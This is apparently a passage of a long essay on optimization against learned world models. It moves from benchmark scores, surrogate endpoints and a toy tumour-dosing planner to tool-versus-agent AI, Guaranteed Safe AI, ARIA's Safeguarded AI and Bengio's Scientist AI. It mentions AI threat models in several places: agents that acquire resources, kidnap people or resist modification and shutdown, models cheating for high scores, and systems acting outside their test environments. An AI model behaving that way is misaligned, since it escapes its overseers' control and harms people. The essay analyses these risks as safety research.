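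The Arc Institute, a biomedical research nonprofit, runs a yearly competition for these models. For the 2025 contest, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 genes, one at a time. Teams received some of the results and had to predict the rest. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, models did not yet consistently beat simple baselines (such as predicting the average cell) across all the scores.

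The contest had three scores. The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether the predicted effect of turning down a gene is closer to the measured effect for that gene than to the measured effects for others. The differential expression score measures how well a model predicts which genes become more or less active. Mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction errors across all genes. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, but the rules didn't penalize this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores.

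PDS had an odd property, which the team that finished third analysed in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025). A model could raise its score by making all its predictions larger. To see why, suppose we measure only two genes. Turning down gene A changes them by +4 and +4, while turning down gene B changes them by +1 and −1. The distance between two results is the sum of the differences for each gene. Here are three predictions for gene A:

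| Prediction for gene A | Distance from measured A | Distance from measured B | Closer match | Average error per gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | B | 4 |
| +1, +1 | 6 | 2 | B | 3 |
| +10, +10 | 12 | 20 | A | 6 |

Multiplying the second prediction by ten gives the right match, but it doubles the average error and makes the prediction worse than predicting no change. When the predictions are very large, little matters except whether each gene goes up or down.

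*Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (2025), a blog post from the last weeks of the contest, reports that participants had multiplied their scores with simple transformations, such as increasing the variance of the data. In some cases, transformed random data scored higher than the top models. So participants could raise their scores without modeling the biology better.

Arc Institute points out that teams in the contest still needed real biological signal to do well on differential expression and reach the top places. The winning team gave its model statistics from the training data, such as how often each gene responded, because purely AI-based methods hadn't reliably beaten statistical baselines. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by the biotechnology company Turbine, whose regression model reached the top of the leaderboard, defends the scores as general-purpose measures and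 argues that the right score depends on how people want to use the predictions. That seems right, because a biologist who wants to know which genes become more active may not mind if every effect is ten times too large, but someone choosing a dose would.

A good score can mislead in other ways. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) notes that highly active genes dominate the usual overall measures. Many of these genes barely change when somebody turns down another gene, so a model can predict them well and still miss the effects that matter. *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026) warns that a score can show how reliably people can recognize the effects in a benchmark without showing that they can predict new ones.

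For the next contest, the organizers used six scores. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that a narrow score encourages teams to optimize for the score instead of the biology. Teams also had to predict how six types of cell would respond to changes without having seen those cells respond to any. The sequencing company Illumina has announced that it won, and credits a dataset covering more than 200 cell lines. Winning this harder test is better evidence of useful predictions, but it only shows that the model beat about 1,500 competitors, and the model could still be too inaccurate to choose a treatment.

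### Surrogate endpoints

A model could predict gene activity perfectly and still mislead researchers about patients. A cancer patient usually wants to live longer or feel better, but measuring survival can take years. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Examples include tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies.

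The number of cells on day 90 is a surrogate too, and it can favour the wrong drug. Suppose a slower drug halves the number of cells every 6 days, but works equally well on resistant ones. For simplicity, suppose patients can also tolerate it for 180 days:

| Treatment | Cells on day 90 | Cells on day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| The original drug | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| The slower drug | 30,500 | 0.93 |

A program that minimized the number of cells on day 90 would choose the original drug.

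Drug regulators face this choice in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, usually on condition that the company runs further trials to confirm the benefit. In a 2024 JAMA study, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed up on cancer drugs approved this way. Fewer than half of the drapproved uses with more than five years of follow-up had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had still converted most of these uses to regular approval, in many cases based on another surrogate, progression-free survival.

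The other drugs may still have been useful. A trial may be too short or too small to detect longer survival, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides part of its effect. Patients with few options may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug now to a proven one in six years. But the study is strong evidence that success on a surrogate is not enough to establish what patients want to know. For example, the FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials showed a smaller delay and no improvement in survival, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011.

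Drug companies usually choose among a limited number of candidates. A program that searched millions of candidates for the one that shrank tumours most would select much more strongly for shrinkage, which is only a surrogate for survival. It would therefore be more likely to find a drug that shrinks tumours without helping patients live longer.

### When plans transfer

A plan is more likely to work outside a model if the model's data cover the situations the plan will lead to. Hafner and colleagues tested this in Minecraft, where two regions, the Nether and the End, look very different from the ordinary landscape. They gave the model video of all three but paired it with actions only for the ordinary landscape. By one measure of picture accuracy, the model's predictions for the Nether and the End still improved by 76 percent as much as they would have with actions for all three. When the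 researchers left out video of the Nether altogether, the model's predictions there were poor.

Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announces an effort to measure how cells respond in far more cell types and conditions than anyone has studied. This should help virtual-cell models, but it is harder to collect data on the situations a treatment plan will lead to, because the plan itself creates unusual ones. For example, two months of a drug can leave a tumour made up almost entirely of cells that were too rare to notice at the start.

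Engineers can also penalize plans whose results are uncertain, by subtracting some multiple of the standard deviation from each estimate. With the ten familiar and ten unusual plans, this changes the highest estimate in each group as follows:

| Subtracted from each estimate | Best familiar plan | Best unusual plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| One standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Two standard deviations | −0.5 | −4.3 |

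A penalty of one standard deviation leaves the two groups nearly level, while a penalty of two usually leads the search to a familiar plan. But a large penalty also rules out unusual plans that are better, and any penalty helps only if the engineers can tell which estimates are uncertain. Ha and Schmidhuber note that models with uncertainty estimates reduce exploitation without fully solving it. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see where their predictions differ. But five tumour models that all assumed identical cells and fitted the first month of scans would make nearly the same wrong predictions about the 90-day plan.

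Experiments can reveal an error that every model shares. In AIntibody, a blind competition to design antibodies, the organizers made and tested 511 antibodies that AI systems had designed or predicted. Aureka (2026), which won the main design task, says in its own press release that its best antibody bound its target about 2,000 times as tightly as the antibody the company started from. The organizers tested the antibodies themselves, so an overoptimistic model could not have produced this result. Binding strength is still only a proxy for whether an antibody will help a patient.

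The doctor with the tumour plan could also check the model with a blood test. On day 60, a test sensitive enough to detect a thousand cells would find about five times as many cells as the model predicts. The doctor could then add a variable for resistant cells and search again. The new search would also use a frozen model, but a different one from the first.

For difficult tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeating a cycle in which the agent acts in the real environment, the engineers retrain the model on what happened, and the agent practises in the new model. The model stays fixed during each search but changes between searches, and its errors change too. The goal also has to carry over to each revised model, which brings back the problem of utility rebinding if the new model's variables have no obvious meaning.

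Using the same check to choose among many plans can make the winner look better than it is. If a laboratory puts a thousand equally good plans through one noisy test and keeps the best result, it should expect that result to be more than three standard deviations too high, as in the table for the optimizer's curse. The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge guards against this by using three of its six cell types for the public leaderboard and keeping the other three for the final test. A doctor would likewise need to test the winning plan on new patients before trusting its score.

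## Can a plan made in a limited model still cause harm?

Even if the model was right about the cells and the cancer never comes back, the tumour plan could still have harmful side effects. A search can miss a side effect because the model predicts it but the goal doesn't include it, or because the model has no variable for it.

### Variables the goal ignores

Suppose the engineers let the tumour program choose a whole number of full doses each day, up to ten. They also add a variable for white blood cells, which fight infection. At $d$ doses a day, the tumour halves $d$ times every three days, and the white cells settle at $100 \times 2^{-d}$ percent of their normal number. The goal is still to get below one tumour cell in the fewest days, with a total toxicity of at most 100.

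| Doses a day | Days to get below one cell | Total toxicity | White cells, percent of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 18 | 90 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.1 |

The search returns ten doses a day. This plan would clear the cancer but leave the patient with almost no white cells, and the patient would probably die of an infection. The toxicity limit doesn't rule it out, because all four plans have the same total.

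*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a general version of this problem. If a goal depends on only some of the variables, a search will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The essay adds that this isn't obviously true when the goal only requires ordinary values. If the goal were to get the tumour below one cell at any time within 200 days, all four plans would score the same. The goal would then neither favour nor penalise plans that lower the white cell count.

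Whether such a plan causes harm depends largely on how the engineers write the goal. Suppose the program maximizes the probability that no tumour cell is left. A higher dose always raises that probability at least slightly, because even a total dose of 150 leaves about a one-in-a-million chance that a cell survives. Without a toxicity limit, the search would choose the largest total dose it could.

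People can catch this kind of harm if they look, because the model predicts it. A graph of the white cell count would alarm any doctor, who could require the count to stay above 10 percent of normal. The search would then return three doses a day for 30 days. That plan brings the count as close to the limit as whole doses allow, so the doctor has to choose a limit that would be acceptable for a whole month. People can manage this with four variables, but nobody could set sensible limits for a million.

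### Variables the model lacks

Now suppose the drug also damages the heart, and the model has no variable for the heart. If the daily damage grows with the square of the daily dose, a plan with $d$ doses a day causes $d^2 \times 90/d = 90d$ units of damage in total. The nine-day plan causes ten times as much damage as the 90-day plan.

The model leaves out the drug's effect on the heart, so the search would return the same plan even if the drug strengthened the heart. The plan still increases heart damage, because the damage rises with the daily dose and a high daily dose shrinks the tumour fastest. A plan can therefore change a variable that its model leaves out.

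This harm is much harder to catch. No graph of the model's predictions can show it. The blood test that revealed the resistant cells would show no problem, because the model's predictions about the tumour are accurate. Someone has to know about the heart already, or follow patients long enough to notice it.

The plan can also harm things other than the patient. Drug companies first extracted paclitaxel, a drug for ovarian and breast cancer, from the bark of the Pacific yew. Stripping the bark killed the tree, and treating one patient took several trees. Chemists later learned to make the drug from the needles of other yews. A model of tumour cells would have given the drug the same high score whether it came from bark or needles.

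### What a report leaves out

Karnofsky's tool displays the best-scoring plan for people to judge. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) argues that this display is one of the difficult parts. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a program recommends a DNA sequence because it will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm by reading it that the protein will even fold as predicted. (They could still make the protein and test it, so they wouldn't have to take the whole claim on faith.)

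An obvious fix, scoring the program on what people understand or do after reading its answer, creates new problems. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, predicting that the patient will despair and commit suicide, which would remove the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky answered with a procedure for using AIXI as a tool. AIXI would calculate a policy, one fixed routine would print it in readable form, and another would answer questions about it, such as how the policy would affect a particular thing. People would change the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more of the process only after it had proved reliable. Karnofsky thought developers would learn more from experiments like this than from working out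 a theory of safe AI in advance.

Yudkowsky objected that AIXI can only have goals about its sense data, so nobody could ask it for a cure. He also doubted that a fixed routine could describe a plan's effects. Suppose there are two ways to get his grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A useful description has to mention the music, so whatever writes it needs to know that music matters to people. It could instead list every effect, but then "we'll be there forever".

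Karnofsky agreed that these problems sounded very hard in the abstract, but replied that software developers solve them all the time. He gave the example of Google Maps, which works from limited data and doesn't think like a person, yet makes good predictions about roads and displays them in a way that people understand. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain, and that the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings was a blend of 107 algorithms whose output would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that the people who built the Netflix entry had good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations, and neither persuaded the other.

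Each of them is right about a different kind of model. With the four-variable tumour model, a program can list every predicted effect of the nine-day plan in a few dozen numbers, just as Google Maps can show a whole route. Yudkowsky's choice between an incomplete list and an endless one arises when a model covers everything in a house or a hospital. But the short list covers only what is in the model, so it omits any effect on the heart, which somebody left out of the model before the search began.

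### The argument about the space of plans

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a conversation with Wentworth, argues that hard tasks are dangerous whoever carries out the plan. If all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would begin by acquiring resources, because money, equipment and influence help with almost anything difficult. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with what people value, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. The argument also applies to a program that prints plans for people to follow, because it has to pick them from the same list.

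The dialogue criticizes people who imagine asking for 100 plans and finding that half of them are reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that human values take 20 bits to specify and that a plan has a 50% chance of satisfying each bit. About one effective plan in a million would then be acceptable, and a random sample of 100 would contain an acceptable plan about one time in 10,000.

MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) gives an example with an agent, an extremely intelligent machine programmed to carry out plans that it predicts will lead to a future without cancer. The shortest path it finds may involve kidnapping people for experiments, and it may resist attempts to change it because they would slow it down.

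In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized a similar argument, that "it is the plan itself that is risky", even if people carry it out. Yudkowsky added that a program could give plans too weak to have enormous consequences, but that it would then be about as useful as a rock. His example of a powerful plan is megabytes of instructions for building tiny machines atom by atom, which no person could check.

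Shah is more optimistic. If people carry out a plan, it can cause a catastrophe only if it is too complicated for them to notice where it is leading. He thinks this could raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes dangerous, perhaps by enough for people to get the help they need first. This seems a good reply for plans that people can follow step by step, but a weaker one for Yudkowsky's megabytes of instructions.

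Counting is the weakest part of the argument because nobody draws plans at random. A system that has learned from doctors' work will mostly propose the kinds of things doctors do, and developers can penalize it for straying from them, as Hafner and colleagues did in Minecraft. The argument is stronger if every ordinary plan fails and the system has to search further from anything people have tried.

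### What the model has to contain

A commenter on the dialogue, evidently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, suggests replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form but is clearly wrong about chess, so Ngo asks what makes curing cancer dangerous when playing chess is not. One reply is that the risk depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Mathematics is hard but isolated, whereas a company has to deal with customers, competitors and governments.

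Another commenter tries to defend the argument as it applies to chess, suggesting that the program might advise its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realize that somebody knows about his affair and lose on purpose. But to find this plan, a program needs a model that includes the grandmaster, his marriage and Madrid. An ordinary chess program models only the 64 squares and the pieces on them, so it will find only chess moves, however long it searches.

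MIRI's example has similar requirements. A search can favour kidnapping only if the model contains people who could be research subjects, some way to capture them, and a link from experiments on them to a cure. It can favour resisting changes only if the model contains the machine itself and the people who might change it. The original tumour program searches only dose schedules. None of these involves acquiring anything, so it doesn't matter how many plans in a larger space would involve doing so.

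*We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function* objects to MIRI's example for a different reason. It doubts that anyone could give a machine this goal so literally, because no instruction tells a computer to carry out plans that it predicts will cure cancer. A commenter answers that people could write the goal if they had an accurate model with variables they understood. Small, hand-built models fit that description best, and they are also the least likely to represent kidnapping. A language model, by contrast, has learned about patients, money and the police from the same texts it learned medicine from, whether or not its developers wanted it to.

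Leaving people, institutions and the program itself out of a model therefore rules out plans that work by manipulating them, but not plans that harm them as a side effect, as the yew trees show. The omission also prevents the program from predicting the effects of its own advice. A route planner may send each driver down the quickest side street, and if thousands follow the advice, the street fills up and everyone arrives later. Similarly, a dose schedule that is best for one patient could use up a hospital's supply if every doctor prescribed it.

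### Goals that don't reward resources

Even an agent with a rich model doesn't have to gain from acquiring resources. A utility function can take actions as part of its input, as well as outcomes. Suppose $A$ is a planner that cares only about curing cancer, and $A(s)$ is the action it would choose in situation $s$. The designers could give a second agent this score for each action $a$:

$$U(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = A(s) \text{ and } a \text{ is permitted} \\ 1 & \text{if } A(s) \text{ is forbidden and } a \text{ is "do nothing"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

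If $A$ would order a new batch of a drug, the second agent orders it too. If $A$ would kidnap somebody, the second agent does nothing and still scores 1. Now let its overall utility be the average score over its lifetime. It can always get the maximum by following the rule, so extra money or power is worth nothing to it. (If the designers added the scores up instead, the agent could gain by running for longer, which might give it a reason to prevent people from switching it off.)

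This example refutes the claim that every agent that maximizes utility will try to gain control of resources, but it doesn't show that training will produce an agent like this. A robot that twitches forever also maximizes some utility function, and nobody expects to build one by accident. The example requires a working planner $A$, which may be dangerous to build, and a definition of "permitted" that covers actions nobody has thought of. Developers can also measure whether a tumour shrank much more easily than they can judge whether every step was acceptable. Similarly, a trading firm knows its profit at the end of the day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

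Ordinary goals can still be safe. The tumour program's $U$ assigns no value to resources, and chess programs beat every human player while considering only legal moves. A narrow goal becomes riskier when the model contains threats to it. An agent whose only goal is to preserve one house could still benefit from more money and guards if it can predict fires and burglaries.

### The cost of leaving people out

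The tumour model is safe partly because it can't be used to plan most of what curing cancer involves. For example, it assumes that patients take every dose. If they miss one dose in five, the 90-day plan delivers 72 doses and leaves about 60 tumour cells instead of fewer than one. An engineer who knew how often patients miss doses could extend the plan to 113 days, but couldn't learn that from a model of cells.

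Trials depend even more on what people do. Suppose a new drug raises the share of patients who survive for five years from 50 to 60 percent. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level needs

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.25 + 0.24}{0.01} \approx 385$$

patients in each group. Now suppose a quarter of the patients in the comparison group get hold of the new drug and benefit fully from it. That group's survival rises to 52.5 percent, and the trial needs about 683 patients in each group. A planner that ignored this would design a trial that was much too small, and people might abandon a good drug.

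Consent is harder to reduce to a number. Patients need to understand what they are agreeing to and feel free to refuse. A model without people can't represent the difference between a volunteer and someone who was never asked. It also can't work out how to get a drug from the factory to a village clinic that has no refrigerator.

The engineers could add some human behaviour to the model as fixed numbers. If patients in the model take 80 percent of their doses whatever the plan, the program can allow for missed doses but cannot influence them, whether through coercion or reminder calls. If the engineers instead let the percentage depend on the plan, the program could find that reminder calls reduce missed doses, but also that locking the ward does, which is a small-scale version of MIRI's example.

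### Advisers and agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only advise will lose out to systems that can act. One reason, an economic one, is that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person's approval takes half the time of a stock trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As the program improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

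This argument is strong for trading but weaker for cancer. In his example of an adviser, a program predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs, and doctors run the trials. Most of the delay comes from waiting to see how long patients live, and removing the doctors wouldn't shorten that wait.

His other reason is that acting makes a system better at learning. Suppose researchers want to estimate the difference between two treatments' average effects, using 120 patients. Results vary by 10 weeks from patient to patient with one treatment but only 2 weeks with the other (these are standard deviations). The variance of the estimate is

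$$\frac{10^2}{n_1} + \frac{2^2}{n_2}$$

With 60 patients on each treatment, this comes to 1.73. With 100 on the first and 20 on the second, it falls to 1.2. Equal groups would need about 173 patients in total to reach the same accuracy. Unlike a program with a fixed set of data, a system that assigns treatments as the results come in can move towards the better split.

Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent should never do worse than the best adviser, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. This argument is reasonable, but it covers only performance, not safety. The gain in the trial comes from new data rather than from the absence of people, so doctors could enter each week's results, follow the program's suggestions for the next patients, and get nearly all the benefit while keeping the power to refuse. However, the program would no longer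 be working from a fixed model.

West (April 2023) asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* whether Karnofsky or his critics had predicted better. The best-known AI systems then mostly answered questions in text, which seemed to support Karnofsky's prediction. By 2026 the evidence favours Gwern, at least for software. Developers sell systems that write code, run it and correct it over many steps, and METR measures OpenAI's models by the length of the tasks they can complete alone. Medicine has changed less, since a program may suggest a drug but people still approve the trial and treat the patients. Gwern expected law and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change in some fields without removing the pressure for it.

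AI systems that act are also harder to confine to a task. In 2026, several AI systems given tasks inside test environments acted on real systems outside those environments.

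## System designs that restrict the world model

A test environment limits what a system can reach, but the system may still know a lot about the outside world and have a goal that depends on it. Some researchers have therefore proposed designs that restrict the system's world model or its goal, such as giving people a model they can audit, training the system so that it is never rewarded for the effects of its answers, excluding information about people from its training data, and giving it a goal that ends when a door opens. Parts of these designs exist, but nobody has built a powerful AI according to any of them.

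### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts what will happen after each possible output from the AI. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then has to show that the AI, or a particular plan it proposes, meets the specification according to the model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

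The tumour program could have a very simple verifier. Suppose the specification is that total toxicity stays at or below 100, and nobody knows which doses the patient will miss. The model could allow every pattern of missed doses, without giving any of them a probability, instead of assuming that a fixed percentage is missed. The verifier would then have to check all $2^{90}$ patterns in the 90-day plan, about $10^{27}$, but a single proof covers them because a missed dose never adds toxicity, so the total can't exceed 90. The verifier can't prove that the tumour shrinks below one cell in every pattern, because in one of them the patient takes nothing.

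Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this treatment of human behaviour because a model of people that was both accurate and understandable to humans would itself amount to a general AI. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A specification can therefore ask for "toxicity of at most 100" but not for "as little toxicity as possible" over an unlimited range, because there would always be a lower value to search for.

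They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator that a neural network learned from data, like the one Dreamer 4 practised in, is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics are higher still. An abstraction is sound if, whenever physics turns a microstate $x$ into $x'$, the coarse model allows the description $c(x)$ to be followed by $c(x')$, where $c$ is the rule that sorts microstates into coarse descriptions. For example, if the coarse model allows hot tea to become only lukewarm tea, every arrangement of molecules that counts as hot tea must turn into one that counts as lukewarm tea.

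Nobody has such a model of a tumour, and producing and checking one would take an immense amount of computation. It would need facts about human cells as well as physics, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on what those cells are like. People have to learn these facts by observation.

### What the proof leaves out

A remark in *Google may be trying to take over the world* states the main objection: "Proofs do not extend to checking the sanity of assumptions." A verifier could correctly prove that the original 90-day plan shrinks the modelled tumour to below one cell, but the real tumour would still grow back from the resistant cells.

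Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan that a verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 91 percent for 90 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. The formula can help engineers decide how long to trust a plan, but they have to base $\epsilon$ on evidence. An engineer who had compared the tumour model with the first month of scans would have set $\epsilon$ far too low.

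Their second reply is that every approach to safety depends on some beliefs about the world, and with a formal model they are at least written down where other people can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer a proof with stated assumptions to an informal assurance, though it doesn't make the assumptions true. They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI could have an accurate model that nobody can audit, and it could unintentionally damage something its model leaves out.

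Another safeguard is to keep comparing the model's predictions with observations while the system runs. If they stop matching, a simpler backup system takes over and brings things to a safe state. The blood test on day 60 would trigger the backup for the resistant cells, but no check of the model's predictions would trigger it for the neglected heart.

The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI is meant to exclude such gaps by requiring the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. This is easy if the specification is "toxicity of at most 100". If it is "the patient comes to no harm", the model must cover effects on the heart, the patient's job and perhaps the yew trees, and somebody has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and has disputed borderline cases, and that an easier measurement may stop tracking harm once a system optimizes for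 it.

They reply that many useful specifications don't need the word "harm". For example, engineers could build a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. For broader specifications, they suggest writing the overall rule in formal logic and using a neural network to classify whether a physical state is an instance of a human concept. The network would be a learned version of $c$. AI systems could also help by finding cases where two proposed definitions of harm conflict. These are reasonable ways to make progress, but a verifier can't prove that the network has learned the right concept unless somebody can define that concept independently.

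### From gatekeepers to secure software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposals before they take effect.

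ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, but the programme's leaders came to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the same capabilities (ARIA, 2025). The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that £18 million meant for machine learning has gone to tools for formal modelling and proof instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

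The tools should let many AI agents build models, specifications and proofs together. Planned features include a database that accepts a new theorem only with a proof, and support for certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a heating controller has to bring a room to 20 degrees. If someone can prove that the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees halves every minute, the room must approach 20 degrees, and there is no need to simulate every possible case. For a controller made from a neural network, a second network might have to learn a quantity that serves the same purpose as the gap, and a small trusted program would then check it.

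Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will increasingly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. That is close to the objection from 2014. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

Cybersecurity comes first among the applications, and it suits the method well because a proof about a program concerns the same code that the computer will run. The gap between the model and the world is therefore much smaller than with a tumour. Some gap remains, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove the security of production-grade software and hardware.

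The programme ends in late 2027, and the 2026 thesis is mostly a statement of aims. The thesis's best evidence comes from HACMS, an older American military programme in which formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a helicopter that carries a crew. Possible later applications include clinical trials and epidemics. For scientific models like these, Ammann says the target of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A proof of consistency would show that a tumour model doesn't contradict itself, but not that it describes real tumours accurately.

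### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, introduced the "Scientist AI", a proposed system that represents people and their goals without having goals of its own. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a separate component that uses those theories to answer questions.

A year later, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a much more detailed version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). In this design, if a clinic's website says that a drug is safe, the training data record that the clinic said so, with the source and the date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs are recorded as facts. The statement "the drug is safe" becomes a latent variable that may help explain why the clinic and others wrote what they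 did.

A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements like this one, and another, the Predictor, gives each a probability. A user can then ask whether the drug is safe instead of what a clinic would say about it. An ordinary language model tends not to separate the two questions clearly because it was trained to predict what people write.

The target for the Predictor is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from a starting distribution $P_0$ and a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records:

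$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $x$ is the context and $y$ the statement in question. Training rewards the Predictor for getting close to $P_n$, and nothing that happens after it answers can affect that reward. If a hospital follows its advice and records the results, the engineers may add those results to the data for a later training run, but they may not use them to choose between versions of the current Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Formally, an invariant Predictor gives the same answer to a question and its reshuffled counterpart, for any reshuffling of future events that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. One such reshuffling swaps heads and tails for a coin nobody has tossed yet, so the Predictor can't favour heads because of what heads would bring about. Bengio and colleagues prove that $P_n$ has this property.

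Some forecasts make themselves true, however. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50 percent, and a 90 percent chance if the forecast is higher, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5 percent and 90 percent would then both be accurate, so choosing between them requires some other criterion. The Predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each forecast, and ordinary code outside it chooses which to publish, using rules that people can read. A commenter found this ambiguity in Karnofsky's `predict`, and the design deals with it by making publication an explicit event in the model.

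### The guardrail and its limits

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It compares the two as log-odds, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system gives no answer:

| Case (invented figures) | Risk if it stays silent | Risk if it answers | Difference in log-odds | With a threshold of 1 |
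|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a dangerous chemical | 0.1% | 1% | +2.3 | Withholds |
| Treatment for a dying patient | 60% | 30% | −1.3 | Answers |

A guardrail is no use if the Predictor lies to it, so the central theorem is about how likely training is to produce a Predictor that would do serious harm despite the guardrail. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them, and let $C$ be the factor by which training could increase that share. Then

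$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated false reassurances. Suppose a dangerous Predictor has to understate the risk on 20 particular questions, and a typical Predictor with the same training error has a 10 percent chance of doing so on each. If those errors are independent, $R$ is $10^{-20}$, and even a $C$ of a billion leaves a negligible probability. But if a single mistaken belief in the network causes all 20 errors, $R$ is 0.1, and a $C$ of only 10 makes the bound useless. Errors in neural networks often have common causes, so the argument depends heavily on evidence about real Predictors.

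The argument for a small $C$ is that training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only by accident. This is plausible, and training this way removes the pressure that led o3 and other models to cheat for high scores. But it is unproven. The theorem assumes that training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors, and somebody would have to test this on a real system.

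The word "harm" is also a problem here, because the guardrail depends on the Predictor's interpretation of it, and the Predictor's training text uses the word loosely. Bengio and colleagues reply that a word's meaning is constrained by all the records it has to fit, including translations, paraphrases and contradictions, and that any remaining doubt should make the Predictor less confident. This resembles the argument that good models will share natural latents, and it has the same weakness in borderline cases.

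The same text contains many examples of people flattering, deceiving and trying to stay alive, and Bengio thinks current models pick up some of their unwanted drives from these examples. He proposes recording who said what, so that the system explains such behaviour instead of imitating it. The paper sets out what this step must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method.

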